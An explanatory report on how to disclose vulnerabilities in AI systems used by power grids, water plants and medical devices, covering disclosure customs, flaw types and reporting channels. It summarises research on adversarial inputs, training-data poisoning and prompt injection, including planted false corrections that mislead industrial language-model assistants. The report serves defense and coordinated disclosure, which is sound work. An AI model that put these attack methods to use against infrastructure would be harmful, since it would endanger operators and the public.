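# Disclosing vulnerabilities of AI in critical infrastructure: what to publish and what to withhold

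## AI in critical infrastructure and the customs of vulnerability disclosure

Critical infrastructure includes the systems that provide power, water, transport, health care and finance. The most commonly cited legal definition, which the US Congress wrote in 2001 shortly after the September 11 attacks, covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the history of that definition and of the US government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so a government that wants a weakness repaired usually has to persuade or compel the owner to repair it.

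Critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI, which has its own vulnerabilities, or weaknesses that someone could use to make a system do harm. Whoever finds one in the AI that helps run a power grid or read a hospital scan has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Operators and the public can respond only to vulnerabilities they know about, but attackers can also read a public notice. Security researchers have debated how to disclose flaws in ordinary software for about thirty years, and people who find flaws in AI have mostly adopted the resulting customs.

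### What AI does in infrastructure now

The best-documented recent case is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid and oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Power plants and lines often go out of service for maintenance, and staff must check every outage request because a wrong entry can cause errors in the engineering studies that depend on it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a 2025 pilot of an assistant that flags odd requests, answers questions about procedures and suggests next steps. The software vendor OATI built the assistant on large language models. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI's engineers trained it on past outages and operating procedures and wrote artificial test cases for it,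 and grid operators then tested its four component agents one at a time.

The assistant has since gone into daily use. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, reports more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, which took analysts around 40 hours to review. Each night, the software now goes through the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes, before the human reviewers start work. The reviewers still make the final decision. Khuhro's figures cover only speed. He gives no rate of missed or false warnings, which someone judging a flaw in the system would most want to know.

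Elsewhere in the power sector, the uses of AI are more routine. Utilities use it to forecast demand and rank equipment for maintenance, Wilden (2026) reported in October in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. If this one person's judgment is even roughly right, many operators would struggle to tell an attack on their AI from an ordinary mistake. The US Energy Department is paying for tools that would support grid operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

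Regulators, too, lack a complete account of how AI is used in critical infrastructure. On September 17, 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Some uses in the state are already known. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Con Edison uses AI to look for failing equipment and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone footage of vegetation.

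AI is easier to count in health care, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized. The list had 1,614 devices in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,230 are in radiology, and none uses generative AI.

Some AI runs closer to the machinery, in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The agencies note that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally or balance loads. In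 the pattern they describe, predictive models work in the operational layers, and language models work in the business offices on data exported from the plant. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. California's assistant is closer to live operations than that pattern suggests, so much depends on whether its reviewers really check its output at the end of a long shift.

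### Three kinds of AI risk

On April 29, 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security released guidelines on AI risk for infrastructure owners, which DHS (2024) announced as the work of CISA. The agencies responsible for the various sectors had by then identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, as reported in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. CISA sorted the dangers into three categories, which SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* reproduces:

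- attacks using AI, in which someone plans, improves or scales up a physical or computer attack with its help;
- attacks targeting AI systems that support infrastructure;
- failures in the design or implementation of an AI tool, which lead to malfunctions or other unintended effects.

Disclosure of AI vulnerabilities covers both attacks on AI systems and failures of design or implementation, because in both cases the weakness lies in the infrastructure's own AI. An attacker might tamper with the data behind a forecast, or plant instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read. A design failure can happen without an attacker. For example, if a plant changes its process, a model trained on the old readings can slowly become less accurate, a failure mode engineers call drift. The two categories overlap in practice, because a person who learns how a system fails by accident may be able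 to cause the same failure on purpose.

Attacks that use AI also matter here because they change how fast people find flaws and use them. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of an article by the cyber policy specialist Melissa Hathaway. She argues that leading AI models can now find exploitable software flaws on their own, at unprecedented speed and scale, while many organizations still run old systems that no vendor supports. Keeping a flaw secret gives protection for less time if other people's models are likely to find it too. But a published hint may also become a working exploit (a method or input that uses the vulnerability) sooner than before.

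### Three schools of disclosure

Martin Jartelius, chief technology officer of the security company Outpost24, describes three schools of thought in SC Media's *Responsible vulnerability disclosure in 2025* (2025).

One custom is full and immediate publication. The best reason for it is that vendors can be slow, and publishing a flaw forces them to act. It also warns every user at once, including those the vendor would never have contacted. Jartelius's example of the harm it can do is PrintNightmare, a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In 2021 researchers posted a working demonstration of it before Microsoft had a working patch, and organizations around the world had to improvise emergency measures.

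Another school favors keeping flaws secret. Its best argument is that, until a fix exists, publication mainly informs people who could not otherwise have attacked. Governments have a further motive, because they can use unpublished flaws for spying. The US National Security Agency kept secret for years the Windows flaw behind its EternalBlue exploit. The exploit leaked in 2017 and was used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which did billions of dollars of damage. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry struck, but many machines, including some in British hospitals, had not received it. Perhaps the most useful lesson for infrastructure is that a flaw stays dangerous until operators install the fix, however promptly the vendor wrote it.

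Coordinated disclosure lies between these positions. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, often 30, 60 or 90 days. This period of silence is called an embargo. Jartelius, like most of the industry, prefers this approach. He acknowledges that it depends on the threat of full publication, since the finder can still go public if the vendor refuses to take responsibility. Without that threat, coordination could become a way to keep flaws secret.

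Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that took time to become accepted. In the 1990s, researchers who felt ignored by vendors posted flaws to open mailing lists, and vendors sometimes responded through their lawyers. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes coordinated disclosure as a thirty-year practice that governments gradually wrote into their rules. US civilian agencies and many federal contractors must now have a disclosure policy. The FDA includes coordinated disclosure in its guidance on medical devices, and the European Union requires it of critical infrastructure entities and software manufacturers. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, tells vendors how to receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories.

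A shared catalog also helped. Since 1999 the non-profit MITRE has run the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. SC Media reports that the list's US government funding nearly lapsed in April 2025, before CISA extended the contract at the last moment.

The customs of vulnerability disclosure fit AI imperfectly. Everyone expects a trained model to make some mistakes, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of a flaw, and retraining a model is less certain to fix a problem than correcting a line of code. Cattell and Ghosh therefore propose a separate process for AI, "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which an adjudicator would decide whether a reported problem counts as a flaw. The process would also cover harms such as bias, which the usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out. Whoever finds a problem would still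 first tell the people who can repair the system.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and equipment that stays in place

People who favor publication often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that only the key should need to stay secret. An army can change a key overnight but cannot quickly replace every cipher device in the field, so it should rely on the secrecy of the part it can change. Engineers now apply the idea to systems of every sort, holding that a system should stay safe even when its design is known.

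Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for someone designing a new system. It also gives reason to doubt a vendor's claim that a product is safe because nobody knows how it works. It is much less useful to an operator whose equipment already violates it. Suppose a pumping station's protection depends on outsiders not knowing how its controller reacts to a certain pattern of readings. Under the principle, nobody should have built it that way, but publishing the pattern does not fix the design, and the operator cannot replace the controller as easily as an army changes a key.

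Many plants are in this position. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that many OT environments rely on older equipment, and they list network diagrams, logic diagrams and asset inventories as information of enduring value to an adversary. These documents describe systems that stay in place for decades. Medical devices can be slow to change because a manufacturer that alters one generally needs to make a new submission to the FDA, unless the agency has already accepted a plan for that change, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. For equipment like this, secrecy can be a reasonable stopgap while the owner arranges a mitigation, which reduces the danger but may not remove its cause. The principle is still a reason not to make the stopgap permanent, though it doesn't set a limit on how long one may last.

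### Who gains and who loses

Vulnerability disclosure in ordinary software usually involves a finder, a vendor and the users. AI in infrastructure involves more parties. In the California case, OATI tailored underlying models using CAISO's own data, so a flaw might come from the base model, the tailoring or CAISO's data, and a different party would need to fix each.

The finder gains credit from publication and, if the disclosure was coordinated, a record of having acted in good faith. That record has legal value in the United States, where researchers have struggled for years to win protection from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the finder loses leverage by publishing, since there is nothing left to withhold.

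The model developer, the company that trained the underlying model, gets free testing but risks its reputation across every product built on that model, including products in industries it knows little about. The equipment vendor, which sells the controller, scanner or control-room software with the model inside, can warn its customers and offer them an upgrade. But it faces support costs and lost sales, and it may have to wait for the developer before it can repair anything.

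Among the businesses involved, operators have the most at stake. An operator that knows of a flaw can switch off the AI feature, return to manual control or watch the readings more closely. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to specify in the purchase contract when they may disable AI features. They also ask vendors to go beyond the usual vulnerability notices and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If a notice becomes public before the operator has responded to the flaw, attackers can learn of it while the system is still exposed. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a private report can have reputational, legal or regulatory consequences. In March 2025, the US government made candid discussion harder by ending the arrangements under which companies and agencies had discussed such matters confidentially since 2006. A replacement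 was under consideration in early 2026.

A regulator learns from publication what to inspect and whom to question. It may also have to explain why it approved the system, or act before it understands the problem. The public can use the published information to press for repairs and take precautions, but it suffers most of the physical harm if an attacker exploits the vulnerability first. Yet members of the public normally take no part in the private talks between finder, vendor and operator, and they learn of an embargo only after it ends. This imbalance is much of the case for outside checks on secrecy.

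### The Traffic Light Protocol

Disclosure can take many intermediate steps between telling one engineer and telling the world. Security teams mark these steps with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colored labels for how far a recipient may share information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines version 2.0, which has four labels and a stricter variant of one of them.

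| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, for example the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organization and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

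The sender chooses the label and may add further restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender first. The term "clients" means those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization, so a water company's household customers do not count. If the sender of a GREEN message does not specify a community, recipients should assume the cybersecurity and defense community, so a finder who wants plant engineers to see a warning should name them.

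The labels rely on trust. According to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), they are not legally binding, but the US government has committed to following them for information that others share voluntarily, unless they conflict with law or existing policy. FIRST adds that the labels are not meant to affect any freedom-of-information laws. A publicly owned utility may therefore have to release an AMBER warning to a citizen who asks for it, unless a law exempts the warning.

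## Identifying the kind of flaw and whether it can be fixed

Coordinated disclosure relies on someone being able to write a patch before the embargo ends, usually after 90 days. Many AI flaws have no patch, so the embargo may end with no fix to announce. It therefore makes sense for the finder to identify the kind of flaw before deciding whom to tell and when to publish.

Most findings are one of four kinds: an ordinary bug in the software around a model, a weakness the model learned in training, instructions planted in text that an AI assistant reads, or a failure that can occur without an attacker. Each kind needs a different repair by different people. Dempsey and Grotto warn in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that too many adopters of machine learning are oblivious to its weaknesses, which include traditional software flaws and susceptibility to attacks on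 the model itself.

### An ordinary bug around the model

Rockwell Automation, a large supplier of industrial controls, sells an embedded machine learning product called LogixAI. In September 2025 the company disclosed that a database inside LogixAI was too open. According to CISA's *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI*, someone already on the plant's internal network could have read sensitive data and possibly changed it. CISA said that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely and that it knew of no public exploitation. The flaw was in the database and might have occurred in any industrial product.

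Customary disclosure practices work well here. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk® Analytics™ LogixAI® Exposed Redis DB* (2025) reports that the company found the flaw in its own routine testing and had already fixed it when it published the notice. There was no workaround, so customers had to install the fix. Installing a fix in a plant that runs around the clock can easily take longer than writing it.

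A bug like this affects every site that runs the same version, in this case 3.00 or 3.01. It affects other products only if they contain the same component, but some components are very common. Cattell and Ghosh point to CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software libraries that many AI products use. The repair is simple to check. The tester repeats the original test on the corrected version and sees whether the database refuses the connection.

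Sometimes a change to ordinary code reduces a problem with the model. The email security company Proofpoint used to return its filter's exact scores, which made the model much easier to copy. According to Cattell and Ghosh, this became the first CVE entry for a problem caused by a machine learning model. They report that Proofpoint dealt with it by returning less information, without having to retrain the model.

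### A weakness the model learned

A trained model can be right nearly all the time and still give a wrong answer when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to its input. Researchers first studied these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, in image recognition. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that the results don't carry over directly to a power grid because false grid readings must still obey the physics of power flow, or the grid's conventional error checks will catch them.

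Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied what happens when operators rely on AI forecasts of demand to restore power after a blackout. They simulated a local network split into four microgrids, small sections that can run on their own generators, and altered a few of the weather values that feed the forecasts. They designed the attack for two kinds of attacker, one who knows the forecasting model completely and one who can only query it and see the answers. In three of the four microgrids, altering four to eight values was enough to make a stage of the restoration plan unworkable. The share of demand left unserved in those three was 81%, 22% and 1%.

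In the worst case, actual demand was about 2,844 kilowatts against a forecast of 2,822, an error of less than 1%, but the generators could not increase their output fast enough to cover it. The same microgrid had absorbed an error of about the same size at an earlier stage, when it had more room to adjust. A plan with so little margin would presumably also fail after an ordinary bad forecast. Chao and colleagues recommend holding more generation in reserve, which an operator can do without changing the model.

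Other results are less alarming. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked the electricity price forecasts that factories use to move production to cheaper hours. Even though the attacker had full knowledge of the forecasting model, the factories kept about 90% of the money they gained by shifting production when the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice. A finder who reports only that a forecast went wrong leaves out how much harm followed, which is the most useful number.

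#### How much the attacker has to know

Researchers disagree about which attackers to worry about, and this affects how much protection comes from keeping a model secret. *QSTAformer* (2025), which presents a model that judges whether a grid's voltage will stay stable, leaves out attackers with no knowledge of the model because it considers the threat they pose to power systems limited. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) treats such attacks as generally weaker but closer to real conditions. An attacker without access can train a stand-in model on similar data, find an input that fools it, and hope that the input also fools the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) considers this the most realistic threat, since companies guard their models closely and can limit queries.

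Recent work on grids supports taking the stand-in method seriously. In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) misled a simulated grid's attack detector without accessing or querying the model, using only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs.

#### Whether the attack transfers

An input that fools one model may do nothing to another. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tested this on models that simulate the cooling of a nuclear plant. Inputs made for one design worked against that design 83% of the time but against the others only 2–6% of the time. Inputs made for two other designs transferred more often, at 9–36%. In tests on simulated grids, *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found that attacks obeying the grid's physics stopped transferring between families of models but could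 still transfer within a family. An attacker with full knowledge of a model could still fool it.

These low rates may be too reassuring. Fenaux and colleagues tried nine attacks on 181 image models and found that attacks transferred best when the stand-in and the target were either both hardened against attack or both unhardened. Most published tests use only unhardened stand-ins, which can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. A tester claiming that a flaw is confined to one product should therefore try several stand-ins, including hardened ones. A report should also make clear whether it describes the general weakness, which is common to a very wide class of models, or a particular working input, which often is not.

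#### What retraining can do

The usual repair is to retrain the model with attack samples included. This requires access to the model and its training data, which normally only the vendor or model developer has. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, using data from SWaT, a working water treatment testbed in Singapore. They generated 112,480 altered samples, which requires complete knowledge of the model under attack, and added them to about 410,000 records of normal operation. The retrained detectors reached 95% accuracy on recorded attacks that were not in the training data.

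That result is less impressive than it sounds because about 88% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%. Mustafa and colleagues also derived their altered samples from the same recorded attacks, so the test is weak evidence about new attacks. Retraining probably helps, but announcing it as a complete fix would be a mistake.

### Instructions planted in text

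Prompt injection means planting instructions for a language model in text it will read, such as a maintenance note. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to stop. In SQL injection, an old attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

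Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, measured how often planted instructions work on language models that process industrial paperwork. They gave five models six tasks, such as writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, or summarizing a chemical's hazards. They hid instructions in the source document or added them to the end of the prompt. The attack succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Instructions hidden in the document succeeded 57% of the time, and an attacker can plant these without access to the assistant itself.

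The average success rate of the same attacks ranged from 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% against a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the overall average probably overstates the danger to an operator using a current model. But even the Claude model, which never obeyed an open command to ignore its original instructions, accepted a planted false "correction" to a fact in 45% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal request. In the maintenance task, false corrections succeeded 97% of the time across all the models.

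Several parties can reduce the risk, but none can remove it alone. The model developer can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, but that fix has to wait for a new version. The company that builds the assistant can add a filter fairly quickly, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He prefers limits enforced by ordinary software, so that an assistant reading a stranger's message, for example, can do no more than the stranger could. This may require the operator to redesign how work passes between its staff and the assistant, which is slower but still works if the model is replaced. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

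### A failure without an attacker

A model that forecasts electricity demand can fail without being attacked, for example after a blackout. When power returns, many appliances start at once, so demand jumps well above normal and then falls back. Chao and colleagues describe the surge with the formula P(t) = P₀(1 + a·e^(−(t−t₀)/τ)), where P₀ is normal demand, t₀ is the moment of reconnection, a is the size of the surge relative to normal demand and τ is how slowly it fades. For homes in the morning they use a = 1.33 and τ = 11.5 minutes, so demand starts at 2.33 times its normal level. A model trained only on ordinary days has no examples of such a surge to learn from. Chao and colleagues apply the formula on top of the forecast, which does not require retraining the model.

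Bad training data is another cause. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on SWaT data to recognize normal operation of the water plant. They then added recorded attacks to the "normal" data, in amounts equal to 1–10% of it. They assumed the attacker knew the general design of the system and could tamper with the training data, but never touched the running detector. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With 1% bad data, chosen at random, four of the five best detectors lost about half their score or more, and one fell from 0.874 to 0.305. Four simpler detectors, which started with lower scores, lost at most 0.068 in any test.

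Ozbek and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen by accident, if engineers mislabel an old incident or misalign its dates when they assemble the records. A finder may be unable to tell whether the bad data came from a mistake or an attack, but the repair is the same. The study covers a single testbed, so the ranking of the detectors may not hold elsewhere. Even so, a detector's score on clean data is a poor guide to how well it handles corrupted data.

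The operator is often best placed to fix such a failure, because it has the site's records and knows which conditions are missing from them. The computing is quick. Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector in less than five minutes, and the fastest took 1.5 seconds. Finding the bad records, collecting data on rare events and getting a changed model approved can take far longer. Some failures need a response sooner, so the operator has to switch to manual control when the unusual conditions arise. Retraining also would not correct a decision made long before anyone writes code, such as whether to use AI for a task at all, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that failures can begin with such decisions.

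This kind of failure will probably also occur at other utilities that use the same forecasting product and have equally few records of blackouts. A mislabeled archive, by contrast, affects only the sites whose models were trained on it.

### Showing that a fix worked

For a learned weakness, a planted instruction or a failure without an attacker, passing one test proves very little, because the model may fail only some of the time. The tester has to repeat the test and count the failures. If a system fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 tries without a failure. More generally, n tries without a failure rule out, with the same confidence, failure rates above roughly 3/n.

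Whether that is good enough depends on the job. California's outage assistant processes about 500 requests a night, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a mistake about every other night. That may be tolerable with human reviewers, but it would not be for software that opens a breaker by itself.

The calculation also covers only the kind of input that the tester tried, and an attacker will look for others. After a model has been retrained to resist an attack, the tester should replay the old attack and search for new ones against the repaired version. For planted instructions, the tester should vary the wording and the hiding place. The tester should also assume that the model obeys the instructions and check whether the surrounding software still blocks the forbidden action. That check has a yes-or-no answer, which is a strong reason to put the safeguard in the software. For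 a failure without an attacker, the tester needs data from the conditions that caused it, and that data must be kept out of the retraining. Missed alarms are usually a better measure than overall accuracy, as the 95% figure from the water testbed illustrates.

Because a later model may bring back a repaired flaw, Cattell and Ghosh recommend keeping the data behind each accepted report and repeating the test from time to time. Customers of a hosted AI service often can't see when the model changes, so a dated record of each test is worth keeping. Majumdar and colleagues also advise checking that the repair has not caused a new problem.

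### The CERT/CC note of 2020

On March 19, 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, issued note VU#425163 about neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, rather than about a particular product. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that anyone who could influence what such a model classifies could force it to make a mistake, and could often choose which mistake. This could take anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. In one of its examples, researchers made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road.

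The standard form for a vulnerability note did not suit the subject. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the flaw was not specific to any one of them, and it left the severity ratings essentially blank. Under "Solution", it wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training and testing models on adversarial examples, and protecting them with the same layers of defense as any other software. It also warned that some other proposed defenses, which process the input first or hide how the model responds to small changes, fail once the attacker knows about them.

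Even without a patch, buyers can cite a notice when they ask a vendor how it tested a model, and engineers can use it to avoid defenses that don't work. In this case, the notice gave attackers little help because the research was already public, but it set no deadlines. Many operators also could not have known whether it applied to them because, as CERT/CC acknowledged, vendors tend not to reveal which algorithms they use.

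Some specialists would question whether the subject deserved a note. Cattell and Ghosh report that many machine learning security researchers give adversarial examples low priority, because they are fragile and simpler tricks often work. US Marines, for example, got past an AI system monitoring camera footage by climbing into a large box. This is a fair objection to treating the note as an emergency warning, but a weaker objection to using it during system design, when an operator can most easily decide not to depend on a single model.

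Two of the note's four authors, Spring and Householder (2021), extended the idea in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* by asking what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers like any others. They considered both algorithms and individual trained models, and used CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as conditions or behavior that allow someone to violate an explicit or implied security policy. A flaw can meet this definition even if no patch exists. Applying the definition requires some idea of what the system must never do, which nobody has written down for many AI products. Without a patch to wait for, the finder has to tie the publication date to something else, such as the time operators need to take precautions.

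### Questions that sort a finding

A finder can settle most of this by answering the following questions, in order:

1. Would the problem remain if a different model, or no model, were in the same place? If so, it is probably an ordinary bug, and the vendor of that component can patch it.
2. Does the problem arise because the system obeys text from someone who has no right to give it orders? If so, it is a planted instruction, and the most dependable repair is to limit what the system can do.
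3. Did someone have to craft the input or tamper with the data? If so, and the text contained no instruction, treat it as a learned weakness or as contaminated training data. If not, it is a failure without an attacker, and the next step is to find out which conditions cause it.
4. What did the tester need: the model itself, the ability to query it, a record of its past outputs, or only public information?
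5. Does the same input work on another model or at another site, and did the tester try models that resemble the ones in use there?
6. How much physical or financial harm follows from the wrong output once the operator's other safeguards have acted?
7. Who can change the part that is at fault, how long will that take, and what can the operator do in the meantime?
8. What test result, over how many tries, would count as fixed?

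## Telling those who can act before the public knows

Once a finder has worked out which part of a system is at fault, they should first contact whoever can change that part, which for most AI flaws is the model developer or the equipment vendor. They should then tell the affected operators, followed by the sector sharing group (where operators in one industry privately exchange security information), and then a government coordinator. These channels are all voluntary, though some companies also have legal duties to report.

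Finders sometimes have good reason to depart from this order. If a site's own mislabeled records cause the vulnerability, only the operator can fix it, so the finder should tell the operator first. If someone could be hurt before the vendor replies, the finder should tell the vendor and the operators on the same day. If the vendor never replies, the finder can go straight to the coordinator.

### The model developer and the equipment vendor

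A developer usually has to reproduce a flaw before repairing it, and the model's name alone is rarely enough for that. One model may come in several versions and modes, and customers may reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers wanted to know the model, the version, the means of access and the user's location, which determines which laws apply. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. A finder should supply these details without being asked, along with the date of the test and the number of tries and failures. Otherwise the developer may try once, see nothing wrong and close the report.

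The equipment vendor needs to know the affected product, its version and settings, and what the AI's output controls. On July 15, 2026, CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. It describes an ideal report as one with a minimal demonstration of the flaw, a written explanation and an assessment of the impact. If a report omits the impact, the vendor may handle routine bugs first because it cannot tell that a slightly wrong forecast could stop a pump.

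The guide also advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to let the researcher check the fix. It recommends keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The agencies oppose blanket nondisclosure agreements and silent fixes, which vendors leave out of their release notes. Customers are much less likely to install a fix if they don't know what it is for.

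If the flaw is in the underlying model, both the equipment vendor and the model's developer need the report, and each should know that the other has it. The vendor can add a filter but cannot retrain the model, and if the finder tells only the developer, the vendor's customers may get no warning.

### What AI vendors accept

Many AI companies provide no way to report a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 36% of the vendors. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

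Companies that provide models did best: 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these products harder to reach than a chatbot on the internet. Still, the figure is worrying for infrastructure, because a demand forecast or a fault detector is more like a data science product than a chatbot.

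Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put particular AI problems in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
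| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors that gave a reason for excluding something most often said that the report would show no real security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Some said that such problems could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not patch them.

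The counts are small, but vendors seem to readily accept a problem that breaks a familiar security rule, whatever the technique behind it. Someone writing a report therefore has a better chance with "An outsider's note caused the assistant to change a work order" than with "the assistant is vulnerable to jailbreaking", even if both describe the same test.

A vendor's written policy also doesn't fully show what it does in practice. The policy for the coding tool Cursor does not mention AI flaws, yet the company has patched one that began with a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to smaller vendors that build someone else's model into a niche product. Much industrial equipment probably fits that description. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to that firm or disclose which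 model they use and where to report its flaws.

### One report for several developers

A researcher who finds a weakness common to several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The 12 reporting systems they surveyed also require different information, with forms ranging from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for one run by MITRE. A researcher who gives up after the first form may leave the other developers uninformed.

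FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues designed for this problem. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on where to report the material, because even possessing it can be a crime. The other answers determine which questions appear next. A finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

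The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. If the finder has named a model, FLARE-AI suggests the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases, and sends the report to those the finder selects. By default it keeps no copy. The finder can also download the report and send it themselves. Some incident databases publish what they receive, so a finder with an unfixed flaw in a grid product should check the list of recipients before sending.

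FLARE-AI helps less when one model sits inside many products. Longpre and colleagues leave tracing flaws through adapted models and programming interfaces to future work. The developer of a hosted model can at least warn its business customers, but there may be no full list of the products built on a model that anyone can download. There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. In its early tests, researchers filed flaws they had already found, which mainly showed where the form was confusing.

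### Operators and sector sharing groups

Operators need to know whether they are affected and what they can do before a fix arrives. The vendor usually tells them, because it has the customer list. CISA and its partners recommend that a notice include the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, any signs of attack, and the available fixes and mitigations. For an AI flaw, operators also need to know which decisions depend on the model and how to work without it.

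If a warning to operators omits version numbers, every operator has to investigate its own equipment, and many can't tell which model a product contains. A warning without a mitigation may only increase the number of people who know about the flaw. Operators rarely need the working exploit unless they are helping to test the repair.

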